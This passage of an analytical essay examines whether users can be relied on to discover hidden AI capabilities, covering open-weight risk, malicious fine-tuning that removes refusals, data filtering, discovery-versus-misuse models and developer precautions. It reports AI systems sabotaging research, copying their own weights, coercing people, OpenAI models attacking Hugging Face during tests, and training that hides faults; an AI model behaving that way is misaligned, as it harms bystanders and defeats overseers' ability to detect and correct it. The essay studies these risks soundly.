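| Attacks on simulated networks | Both scored zero without hints | Not compared |

The biology training helped considerably, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. It still did worse than human experts at finding errors in procedures. The hacking training made little difference. The original model had never refused these tasks, and web searches turned up helpful information only 4 percent of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional challenges.

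"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" concluded that publishing the weights of gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open-weight models but would not significantly advance them. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The team didn't give the other open-weight models the same malicious training, so its comparison was cautious and probably overstated how much GPT-OSS would add. The results are a less reliable guide to the most that GPT-OSS could do, because the team used simple scaffolds and fairly small sets of training data, which included no previously unknown flaws in real software. That omission looks more important now that AISLE's scanner has used the smaller GPT-OSS-20b to find a 26-year-old bug.

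### Can a developer leave dangerous knowledge out?

Another approach is to keep the model from learning dangerous material in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training language models from scratch with and without text that could help someone make a biological weapon. (Kyle O'Brien, who led the study with Casper, is not the O'Brien of *Deployment corrections*.)

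They filtered the training documents in two stages. A program first checked each document for terms such as "pathogen". If a document contained at least two, they used a small AI model trained on examples labelled by experts to decide whether to remove it. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training. In a stricter version, they removed every document with at least two of the terms, about 8 percent of the text in the main phase of training.

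The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The team tested them with multiple-choice questions that were harmless in themselves but covered biology that could matter for a weapon. They had to discard many questions because other models could answer them from the choices alone. On the original set, always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing.

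The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and did about as well as the unfiltered model in other areas. The team then tried to teach them the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of further training, each of which adjusted the weights using a small batch of text. The filtering remained effective, whereas safeguards that developers add after the main training had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

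The filtered models also stayed ignorant after ordinary further training on Wikipedia articles, but the same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to scramble its own processing of harmful material. This difference matters because, as *Beyond the Binary* warns, well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they adapt it to their own work.

Filtering did not stop the models from doing well when the team gave them a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped here, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied passages. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues note that an attacker who can find the passage may not need the model much. A model could still help, though, by finding and combining many passages.

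They also acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a large obstacle in absolute terms, since their attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. Getting good training text may be harder. The documents and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to produce.

A weaker filter may do very little. When OpenAI trained GPT-OSS, it roughly halved the amount of text from several biology collections. Wallace and colleagues found that the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that reduction.

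Filtering can't remove a capability that the developer hasn't thought of. It also seems better suited to specialised facts than to general skills. A developer can remove papers about dangerous viruses and still have a useful model, but a model needs to understand code to be a good programmer, and much of that understanding also helps it find security flaws.

### Tests of open-weight models in 2026

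*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers always test a model under hostile fine-tuning before publishing its weights. Attackers have other options, such as merging the model with another or editing its weights directly, and current safeguards typically fail against at least some of these methods. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that researchers still don't know how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

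The closest counterpart to OpenAI's study was Thinking Machines Lab's work on Inkling, an open-weight model it released on 15 July 2026. The company explains in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that it fine-tuned versions of Inkling because refusals can't be a durable safeguard when anyone can train them away. It also hired outside testers, including FAR.AI for weapons and hacking and Apollo Research for behaviour such as scheming. The testers found no capability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models already allowed.

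Governments tested another model shortly before its weights were due to be published. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Between those dates, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), released their results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

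Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome of an attack, on any of 41 tasks involving flaws in Chrome. The best hosted models, with their external safeguards switched off, achieved it on an average of 20. But in one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its own safeguards didn't stop it from trying. Moonshot has since published the weights, as TechInformed reported.

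The agencies' test came early enough for Moonshot to change its plans. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) came too late for that, appearing about three weeks after Z.ai published the weights. CAISI left the model's built-in safeguards in place, so the results are closer to what an ordinary user could do than to the worst case.

Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3, delaying publication of the weights by two weeks so that selected security partners could test the model first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company also acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model afterwards. Testers can run many tests in two weeks, but most of the recorded discoveries by users came more than two weeks after release.

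### What does one more model add?

Publishing a dangerous model matters less if people can already get the same help elsewhere. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues use "marginal risk" to mean the risk an open model adds beyond that of existing tools. If a criminal can already write good fraudulent emails with a published model, a second model that writes them equally well adds almost nothing to the risk of fraud.

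It is fair to ask what changes when a model's weights are published, and both OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab relied on a version of that question. Asking it can also prevent a double standard in which critics blame a new model for information that anyone could find with a search engine.

Small increases in risk can add up across releases. If each new model is 3 percent more dangerous than the last, the danger will double after 24 releases, even though the developer can truthfully say at each release that its model adds little. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering the total risk as well as the risk each model adds.

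Capabilities can also rise sharply from one release to the next. In Z.ai's results on ExploitBench, three models released within about two months scored 24.4 percent (GLM-5.2), 32.2 percent (Kimi K3) and 54.4 percent (GLM-5.3). Marginal risk is hard to estimate for a hidden capability, because a developer can compare two models only on the abilities it has measured. A new model could match its predecessor on every test yet have a dangerous skill that nobody tested.

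### Research and defence with open weights

Open weights also help people find problems. Outside researchers can retrain a published model, examine its internal activity and repeat an experiment years later on the same version. Users of a hosted model can do little of this, and the developer may change or withdraw the model. AISI uses open-weight models for some of its safety research. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could study what the filtering had changed.

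Researchers may therefore find a hidden capability in an open-weight model that they would have missed in a hosted one. They can't get the model fixed, but they can warn other developers, who may have the same problem in a hosted model or one they haven't published yet.

The rest of society can also respond. If a model becomes good at finding security flaws, developers can use it to find and fix flaws in their own programs before attackers do. Z.ai claims that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, and it offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. If a model helps people design dangerous viruses, companies that make DNA to order can screen what customers buy. These defences work against every copy of the model, including stolen ones.

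Safeguards on hosted models can hinder defenders. When Hugging Face investigated a breach involving OpenAI's models, it turned to GLM-5.2 after leading US models refused to help. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, considers this overstated, saying that a hospital can't change tactics within a week as a ransomware gang can.

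The length of the exposure window then depends on how quickly defences are introduced. In the bank example, if banks could introduce their new check in five days instead of 180, the losses would be the same as with a hosted model. The premise that someone can correct the problem would still be true, with the banks making the correction.

### Do hosted models give enough warning?

The best hosted models have usually been ahead of the best open-weight ones. Millions of people may therefore discover what a new level of ability makes possible while developers can still restrict it, giving everyone else time to prepare before an open-weight model catches up.

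Estimates of the lag vary with the ability and the method.

| Published | Ability | Lag behind hosted models | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Overall | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Overall, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

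The latest estimate of the lag for hacking is six to seven months. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so this doesn't show that the lag has grown since July. AISI's figures suggest that it had shrunk from a range of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

Earlier hosted models give a useful warning only if open-weight models develop roughly the same abilities. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 was about two months closer to the frontier in hacking than it was overall, so the lag can differ between abilities. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 slightly outscored the best hosted models in its comparison on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. If an open-weight model is the first to gain an ability, there is no earlier hosted model to learn from.

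Some open-weight models may also be weaker than they appear from their test scores. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that open models lag closed ones by eight to ten months on private tests but only four to six on public ones, which developers can more easily train for. Import AI (2026), a newsletter about AI research, suggests that open-weight models sometimes apply their skills less well to unfamiliar problems. If so, defenders would have more time, but they couldn't be sure how much.

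Safeguards can make hosted models a poor guide to what open-weight models can do, too. If a hosted model refuses to help with dangerous biology, most of its users will never learn how well it could have done. Someone who removes the refusals from an open-weight model may be the first to learn how much such a model can help. A company can also restrict its strongest model to a few organisations, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, and then the public can't test it at all.

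The time users take to discover a capability in a hosted model, plus the time society needs to prepare for it, must also be no longer than the lag before open-weight models catch up. If the lag is six and a half months and users discover the capability after one month, society has five and a half months to prepare. If discovery takes eight months, as it did with GPT-OSS-20b's bug-finding, an open-weight model could have the capability six weeks before anyone knows to prepare for it.

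Some defenders also need more time than others. A browser company can send an update to most of its users within days, while a hospital may have to keep using an old machine for years after the manufacturer has stopped supporting its software. An attacker with an open-weight model can still use it to look for targets like the hospital after most browser users have updated.

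## What if a single misuse could be catastrophic?

Fraud does its damage a little at a time, but a single misuse might start an epidemic that no later correction could undo. For this kind of harm, a developer needs to know how likely someone is to cause a catastrophe during the exposure window.

### A race to find the capability

Suppose a hosted model has a hidden capability that could help someone kill a great many people. An honest user may discover and report it, or a malicious user may find it first. Let μ be the expected number of harmless discoveries per year, λ the expected number of catastrophic misuses per year, and T the time in years the developer needs to correct the model after a harmless discovery.

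If both rates stay constant and neither affects the other, the honest user gets there first with probability μ/(μ + λ). The chance that nobody causes a catastrophe while the developer is working on the correction is e^(−λT). Multiplying the two gives the chance of escaping harm, so the chance of a catastrophe before the correction is:

1 − [μ/(μ + λ)]e^(−λT)

If μ = 10, λ = 0.1 and T = 0.1, honest users need about 36 days on average to find the capability, the developer needs about 36 more to correct it, and a catastrophic misuse would happen about once in ten years if nobody intervened. The formula then gives a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. About half of that risk comes from the time before discovery, so even an instant correction would leave a risk of 1 percent.

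Suppose that, if a model has a hidden capability, there is a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe that would kill a million people. That amounts to about 20,000 expected deaths. If the developer thought before release that the model had a 5 percent chance of having the capability, the expected toll would be about 1,000 deaths, and a test with a 50 percent chance of finding the capability would reduce it by about 500. That reduction would justify the cost of almost any test.

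These rates are invented, and nobody has good data for the real ones. The value of μ is especially doubtful in biology, where most users could not tell a dangerous answer from a plausible mistake. If honest users would recognise the capability only once every two years (μ = 0.5), the risk rises to about 17 percent.

The risk also grows with the time needed for a correction:

| Time from discovery to correction | Chance of catastrophe first |
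|---|---|
| 0.1 years | 2% |
| 1 year | 10% |
| 10 years | 64% |
| 30 years | 95% |
| Never | 100% |

The last row assumes that the weights are published, so the developer cannot recall them, and that no other defence ever appears. As T grows without limit, e^(−λT) shrinks to zero and catastrophe becomes certain. But people would probably develop other defences, such as vaccines or restrictions on access to laboratory supplies. If these halved the rate of misuse every year after the discovery, the total risk would level off at about 14 percent, which is seven times the risk with the hosted model.

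### Why the rates may not stay constant

A public post about a discovery can make misuse more likely. If the post raises λ tenfold, to one catastrophe a year, the risk goes from 2 to 10 percent, even though the developer still corrects the model in 36 days. A private report would avoid most of this increase.

The rates at which honest and malicious users discover a capability can also rise and fall together. A new scaffold or prompting trick helps both groups, and a capability that is hard for one group to find is usually hard for the other. If both rates were ten times lower, the malicious user would still have a 1 percent chance of finding the capability first, because that chance depends only on the ratio between the rates. Obscurity alone therefore gives little protection against a malicious user finding it first. The ratio may be worse for dangerous capabilities than for harmless ones,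 since attackers search for them on purpose while most other users have no reason to.

Ignoring uncertainty about λ can lead a developer to underestimate the risk. Suppose a developer thinks the rate is equally likely to be 0.01 or 1 a year. The risk would be 0.2 percent in the first case and 18 percent in the second, for an average of 9 percent. A developer who used only the geometric mean of the two rates, 0.1, would estimate 2 percent, less than a quarter of that average.

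A correction comes in time only if the developer makes it before the attacker gets the last answer they need from the model. An attack with a virus might take months of laboratory work after that point, and the developer can't take back text that the attacker has saved. A developer who corrects the model in the second month of that work might wrongly believe the correction came in time because the attack hasn't happened yet.

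### Keeping options open

Economists have studied a similar problem in decisions about land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced what economists now call quasi-option value, the extra value of postponing an irreversible decision when more information is expected.

For example, suppose a dam would earn $10 million at first. Later it will turn out either to be worth another $60 million or to cost $40 million, with equal probability, and nobody can remove it. The later outcome is worth $10 million on average, so building now is worth $20 million. A planner who forgets that the uncertainty will clear up would value building later at only $10 million, and so would build now. But a planner who waits can skip the dam if the news is bad, so waiting is worth half of $60 million, or $30 million. The quasi-option value is the $20 million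 difference between these two estimates of the value of waiting.

Irreversibility alone does not make waiting the better choice. If the dam earned $25 million at first, building it immediately would be better despite the risk. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress in *Quasi-Option Value* that the original paper never denied this.

Fisher and Hanemann also make explicit an assumption that matters a great deal for AI. Arrow and Fisher supposed that information would arrive with time whether or not anyone built anything. If people can learn about the consequences only by going ahead, the case for some development is stronger. An oil company, for instance, may have to drill exploratory wells to learn whether a field is worth exploiting. But a biologist can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without cutting the forest down, and Fisher and Hanemann thought most environmental decisions were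 more like this.

Relying on users to find a model's hidden capabilities seems reasonable for many everyday abilities, because testers can't reproduce the knowledge and curiosity of millions of people. It is less convincing for catastrophic misuse. To learn whether a model can correct mistakes in work with dangerous viruses, a developer can hire virologists to test it, and they will recognise a good answer more reliably than the public would.

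Publishing a model's weights is the closest equivalent to building the dam, so Arrow and Fisher's reasoning favours delay whenever testing or hosted use could still reveal something important. Hosted release is easier to reverse because the developer can withdraw access, but doing so cannot undo a catastrophe that a single user has already caused.

Fisher and Hanemann add that it matters how much development people need in order to learn. If one exploratory well reveals nearly everything, there is little reason to drill a hundred.

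### The case for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky was much more suspicious of delay. In his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, he contrasted anticipation (preventing harm) with resilience (learning from harm and recovering). *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of the book, explains that Wildavsky nearly always preferred resilience.

Wildavsky argued that nobody can be certain of an action's effects in advance and that the same things often bring both danger and safety. A rule that keeps a model off the market because it might help a terrorist may also keep it from someone developing a vaccine. He also held that a system as a whole stays safe because its parts take risks and sometimes fail. On this view, many small failures teach people to cope with surprises, so a society that forbids them will be less prepared for a large failure.

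Anticipation also requires a lot of knowledge. *Risk and Safety*, by Wildavsky and Wildavsky, points out that people have to know what will go wrong, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience instead depends on general resources such as wealth, knowledge and capable organisations, which people can use against dangers they never foresaw. For example, a hospital with spare beds can use them in an epidemic of any origin.

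Wildavsky's argument is a good reason to rely on users when the harm is recoverable, such as fraud or spam. But it assumes that a failure stays within one part of the system. He noted that backups work only if one part can fail without bringing down its replacement. An epidemic, for example, could fill every hospital in a region at once, leaving none able to take another's patients.

Wildavsky favoured anticipation over trial and error only where people can predict the danger well and know what to do about it. By definition, a developer can't predict a hidden capability well, so this rule would recommend trial and error even when the first error could be catastrophic. An exception in an earlier essay fits catastrophic misuse better. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that if the slightest error could spread into a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate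 the difficulties they could not recover from.

Short doubted that trial and error deserved so much of the credit for past gains in safety. Scientists discovered many hazards through research and careful monitoring, often with active government involvement. He also objected that Wildavsky added up society's gains and losses without asking how they were distributed. People who might die from someone else's experiment have little reason to be comforted by its benefits to others. Comparing AI users to volunteers in a drug trial has the same problem.

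### Learning about AI by adopting it

The economist Joshua Gans brought the two sides together in a model of AI adoption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). His paper responds to *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023), which concluded that society should adopt transformative technologies gradually while it learns about their risks. In that earlier paper's model, people learn as time passes, regardless of how widely they use the technology. Gans calls this lab learning and compares it with learning by doing, in which only adoption reveals the harm. Fisher and Hanemann had drawn almost the same distinction for land.

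Gans imagines a planner who chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period. With probability q, it also causes damage d, which is larger than b. The more widely people adopt AI in the first period, the more likely the planner is to discover any damage before the second. The planner values second-period results at a fraction δ of first-period ones.

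If adoption is reversible, the planner can stop as soon as the damage appears. Full adoption in the first period is then worth b − qd for that period, plus δ(1 − q)b for continuing if AI proves harmless. The total is positive when q is below:

(1 + δ)b/(d + δb)

(The 2024 manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator of this result, but the algebra gives a plus.) If b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, the planner should adopt AI as long as the chance of damage is below 39 percent. Without any chance to learn, the limit would be 25 percent. If the chance of damage is 30 percent, adopting AI means accepting an expected loss at first to find out whether to continue.

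If adoption is irreversible, the planner also has to live with the damage in the second period. With the same numbers, full adoption at the start is best only when q is below about 15 percent. Without learning, the planner should adopt AI fully when q is 20 percent and not at all when it is 27 percent. With learning, partial adoption is best in both cases, because irreversibility leads an optimistic planner to wait for news before adopting fully, and the need to learn by doing leads a mildly pessimistic one to adopt some AI.

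Gans focuses on harms that are "not unprecedented in recent history", such as job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. His model suits these because the damage grows with adoption and the planner can observe it before it becomes overwhelming. Catastrophic misuse may need only one user, in which case keeping adoption low does not keep the damage low. The planner may also see no clear sign of the danger before the catastrophe happens.

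A period without visible damage is also weaker evidence of safety in such a case. In Gans's model, full adoption without visible damage proves that AI is harmless. Suppose instead that a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a catastrophic capability, which somebody would misuse once in ten years on average. If honest users can't recognise the capability, a year without a catastrophe should lower the developer's estimate only to about 9 percent.

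In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans calls for more small-scale experiments that reveal harms while people can still contain the damage. Such experiments are hard to find for catastrophic misuse, because limiting the number of users does not necessarily limit the possible harm.

### What developers did when tests could not rule out danger

In 2025, developers had to decide how to handle models that might be able to help with biological weapons. Anthropic's rules required stronger protections if a model reached a danger threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic applied these protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having determined that the model had reached the threshold, according to the company's *Activating ASL3 protections*.

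Some of the protections made it harder for users to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Others made it harder to steal the model's weights, and Anthropic intended these to withstand sophisticated attackers other than governments. The company had begun preparing both kinds before it had a model that might require them, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It could therefore take the precaution without delaying the release for long.

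Jared Kaplan of Anthropic told TIME, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, that the company worried its new model might help a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon than they otherwise could, but was not claiming to know the model was dangerous. Anthropic could relax the stricter safeguards if further tests showed that the model didn't need them.

OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, which could research a subject online, operate a web browser and run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* says the company treated the product as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, and turned on the corresponding safeguards, without "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI later took the same precaution with the reasoning version of GPT-5. Bengio and colleagues report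 that several companies took such precautions that year.

These decisions reversed the burden of proof that Brundage had worried about, at least in this one field. The companies took precautions without waiting for users or anyone else to supply overwhelming evidence of danger. They still released the models, which was a compromise between withholding them and relying only on users to discover their capabilities.

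A safeguard that blocks nine in ten catastrophic misuses lowers λ from 0.1 to 0.01 and the risk from 2 percent to 0.2 percent. But a broad safeguard may also refuse the honest users who would have discovered the capability. If it also reduces μ from 10 to 1, the risk falls only to about 1.1 percent. Developers can partly offset this by giving trusted specialists a version with fewer refusals.

The precaution also covers only the dangers a developer has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model trained partly on genetic data might identify biological threats that people have missed.

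By 2026, developers were restricting models' hacking abilities more tightly, and they had less doubt that the danger was real. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but at first give only trusted testers access to its most powerful hacking abilities. Anthropic's earlier limit on Claude Mythos Preview was broader, covering the whole model.

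OpenAI's plan for Astra lets the company control who can explore a dangerous ability while leaving the rest of the model open, so ordinary users can still discover harmless surprises. However, a capability that is still hidden would also be open to ordinary users.

### Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption

Knowledge that a model produces can remain dangerous even after the developer switches the model off. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography uses mathematics to keep messages private and prove who sent them. The weaknesses were in the mathematics itself, so they had always existed.

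Both companies reported their findings to the US government. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the country's standards for post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. They restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

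Anthropic had been more open about earlier findings. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use, so readers could learn from the details but couldn't immediately use them to harm anyone.

For the later weaknesses, correcting a model is only a small part of the response, because an attacker who knows the mathematics doesn't need the model that found it. Systems stay exposed until people replace the vulnerable cryptography, which takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to post-quantum methods by the middle of 2027, instead of several years from now, and to finish the critical ones sooner. Other organisations may take longer.

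Attackers learn even from a careful announcement that there are weaknesses to find and that AI models can find them, which may encourage more attackers to look. The two companies' separate discoveries also suggest that a third group could do the same. But without some announcement, few organisations would have hurried to replace their cryptography.

Pre-release evaluation worked here, since the researchers found the weaknesses before the public could use the models. If the companies had relied on users to find them, the first person to discover a weakness might have posted or sold it. Both companies said they test for cryptographic ability partly because early discovery gives defenders time to act.

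Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argues for careful disclosure rather than slower research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), she writes that cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open attempts to break it. Mathematical discoveries may not stay within one country or a few AI companies, so slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making them. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

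The race calculation supports her if adversaries work independently. Halving the rate of harmless discovery from ten a year to five, with λ unchanged, would raise the risk from about 2 percent to about 3 percent. The argument is weaker if adversaries depend on the research, for example by copying published techniques or stealing the models, because slowing the research would then slow them too.

Cryptography is also an unusually favourable case because defenders already have a replacement. A company can install new software once it learns that the old mathematics is weak, but people can't replace their immune systems. A researcher who discovers how to make a virus more dangerous may help others develop a vaccine, but developing it could take much longer than using the discovery to cause harm. Goldwasser's distinction between disclosure and discovery still applies in biology, but the case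 for making the discovery at all is much weaker there.

### Materials, skill and intent

A sceptic might reply that a hidden capability is rarely enough to cause a catastrophe. To start an epidemic, an attacker needs the right materials, the practical skill to work with them and a willingness to kill many people. An AI model can't supply all of these, so even a very capable one might not make such an attack likely.

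Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people a year want to carry out such an attack. If one in 100 could get the materials and one in 100 of those had the skill, λ would be 0.1 attacks a year, the rate used in the race. If a hidden capability made up for enough missing skill that one in ten of those with the materials could succeed, λ would rise to one attack a year. The chance of a catastrophe before correction would rise from 2 to 18 percent, even though the model had supplied no materials and changed nobody's intentions.

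The reply is therefore strongest when the model provides something that was always easy to get, such as textbook facts about a virus, and weakest when it provides the one thing an attacker lacks. For many attackers that may be practical skill, which is why Anthropic and OpenAI both defined their biological thresholds in terms of help to people with little training.

Multiplying the fractions also assumes that the requirements are independent, which they aren't. A trained virologist is likely to have both the skill and access to a laboratory. If everyone who could get the materials also had the skill, the same 1,000 people would carry out ten attacks a year. Nothing like that happens, so people with the training must very rarely want to use it for an attack. A model that gave untrained people the same skill would weaken that protection, because acquiring the skill would no longer take years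 in a profession.

Organised attackers may gain less from a model's hidden capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart note that a capable group might find it easier to pursue its goals directly than to draw out the abilities of a model that is no better than its own experts. They expect this to change if models surpass people, or if a weaker model can automate an attack cheaply on a large scale.

Hacking requires far fewer materials. An attacker can rent computers and needs no laboratory, and a model can carry out many of the steps itself, as Claude did in the 2025 espionage campaign. Intent may then be the only important requirement left. But people can eventually repair the damage from most cyberattacks, so fewer of them are catastrophic. An attack that shut down a region's power and water for weeks could be an exception.

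## Does weak testing before release matter in other ways?

According to the argument for relying on users, under-elicitation matters only where harm is fast or irreversible. One slow, repairable harm that better testing would have prevented is enough to refute that claim. The bank-letter fraud is a small example, since a $5,000 test would have prevented $35,000 of expected losses. But a defender of the argument could say such losses are too minor to make weak testing a serious problem.

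Larger counterexamples would have to involve harms that users can't discover in time, or decisions that depend on test results in some other way. Some of these harms are irreversible, so they fall under the exception for irreversible harm. That exception is therefore wider than it first appears, but the conclusion still holds.

### Harm before the public has the model

A company's staff can use a new model before its release, for example to write code or run experiments. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) describes three dangers of this period. Criminals or governments may steal the model's weights. Employees may secretly misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons. An AI agent may also pursue unintended goals, such as by sabotaging research, copying its own weights to outside computers, or persuading or coercing people into helping it. This last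 danger can arise even during training.

METR argues that powerful AI is more like a dangerous pathogen than an ordinary product. A carmaker can leave crash tests until shortly before sale because the main risk is to the buyer. Scientists who study dangerous pathogens have to take precautions much earlier, because an accident or theft at the laboratory can hurt people outside it.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 during internal security tests, and OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible. So the public would never have had a chance to discover what that model could do.

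The exposure window begins at release, so it leaves out harm from a company's own use of a model before then. Suppose a company's engineers use a new coding model for 60 days before release, and it introduces faults that cost $5,000 a day to repair. The company will have lost $300,000 by the time it releases the model. The harm is slow and the engineers can undo it, but customers can't help them find it before release.

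Employees are users too, but there are far fewer of them than customers. If one person in a million would notice the problem on any given day, 100 million customers would notice it about 100 times a day, while 2,000 employees would take about 500 days on average to notice it once. Employees probably know the model better and watch it more closely, which would narrow the gap, but they are also less varied than the public.

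Harm during internal use therefore refutes the conclusion as worded. Theft of the weights is irreversible, so it only widens the exception.

Much of the harm may already have happened by the last week before release, so these problems don't justify more testing then. METR recommends putting more emphasis on earlier tests, at the latest before staff start using a model widely. It also wants companies to forecast what a model will be able to do and avoid building one that their safeguards can't handle. METR still considers testing before release probably necessary, but not sufficient.

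Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, goes further in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). He says that "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", because a smart model with bad goals will already cause harm during training or internal tests. His claim may be too strong for misuse by outsiders, who still need access to the model or its weights.

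OpenAI has since moved some of its checks earlier. Seetharaman reported for Reuters that the company paused much of its model development for two weeks after the July attack to improve its defences. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation, which tests whether the model behaves as its developer intends and can block even internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate precautions for research, internal use and public release.

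Testing one model at a time can also miss risks that come from how a company uses its models together. METR (2025) announced plans for regular assessments of the risk that each AI company as a whole might lose control of its systems. These assessments can cover models that a company does not plan to release.

The July attack also shows that testing itself can be dangerous. A company that tries hard to draw out a model's hacking ability needs to be able to contain the model if the attempt succeeds.

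### Slow harm that nobody notices

Slow harm leaves people time to respond, but they won't respond until they notice it. The bank-letter fraud cost its victims $700,000 in total, but a harm that costs $1,000 a day and goes unnoticed for ten years adds up to about $3.65 million.

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth examines why people might fail to notice problems. In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. Wentworth thinks people will probably survive AI if they can do the same with it, so researchers should concentrate on the cases where this process breaks down. A sudden jump in AI's capabilities and an AI that behaves well to deceive people were already familiar causes. Wentworth adds several others that can occur without either.

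Weak testing also matters because people may hide problems while trying to fix them. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers write software that fails silently, so the dashboard shows fewer errors while customers have as much trouble as before.

Wentworth sees the same danger in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's behaviour and the developer trains it to earn higher ratings. This may fix some problems, but it also favours mistakes that the raters systematically overlook, even if the model is neither clever nor trying to deceive anyone.

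Weak testing before release directly threatens iterative deployment, which depends on learning from each release. Suppose users report 100 kinds of fault and the developer trains the next model until the reports stop. If the training removes 80 of the faults and makes the other 20 too subtle to notice, the reports will stop just as they would if it had removed all 100. Training on users' ratings helped produce the flattering version of ChatGPT, although that flattery was crude enough for people to notice within days.

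Problems can also go unnoticed because people don't know what to look for. In Wentworth's example, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The design works, and people all over the world start using it. Nobody thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. The AI would have said yes, but it doesn't mention the danger without being asked. Normal use doesn't reveal the problem, so it stays hidden until somebody works out how to misuse the generator.

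That example involves a possible catastrophe, so the argument's exception already covers it. It still shows why having many users may not help, since a million people who all ask whether the generator produces electricity will learn nothing about bombs.

Even a correct warning may not help people who lack the knowledge to judge it. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder. If one adviser says the powder will explode and another says it is part of a ritual for seeing distant places, the lord can't easily tell who is right. A developer could be in a similar position if one user reports a dangerous ability in a field its staff don't understand and another insists the answers are nonsense.

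Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol. Lead made engines run more smoothly, but the damage to people's health was hard to see and slow to appear. He argues that a laboratory test could not have revealed the problem, because the test would have had to run for decades on a large scale, as the petrol's public use in effect did.

Leaded petrol is a less clear-cut example than that, because lead was already a well-known poison when companies began adding it to petrol in the 1920s, and some doctors and scientists warned against it at the time. Part of the failure was that people didn't act on the warnings. Lead can also permanently damage children's brains, so the harm was irreversible as well as slow. The example therefore widens the exception but doesn't refute the conclusion.

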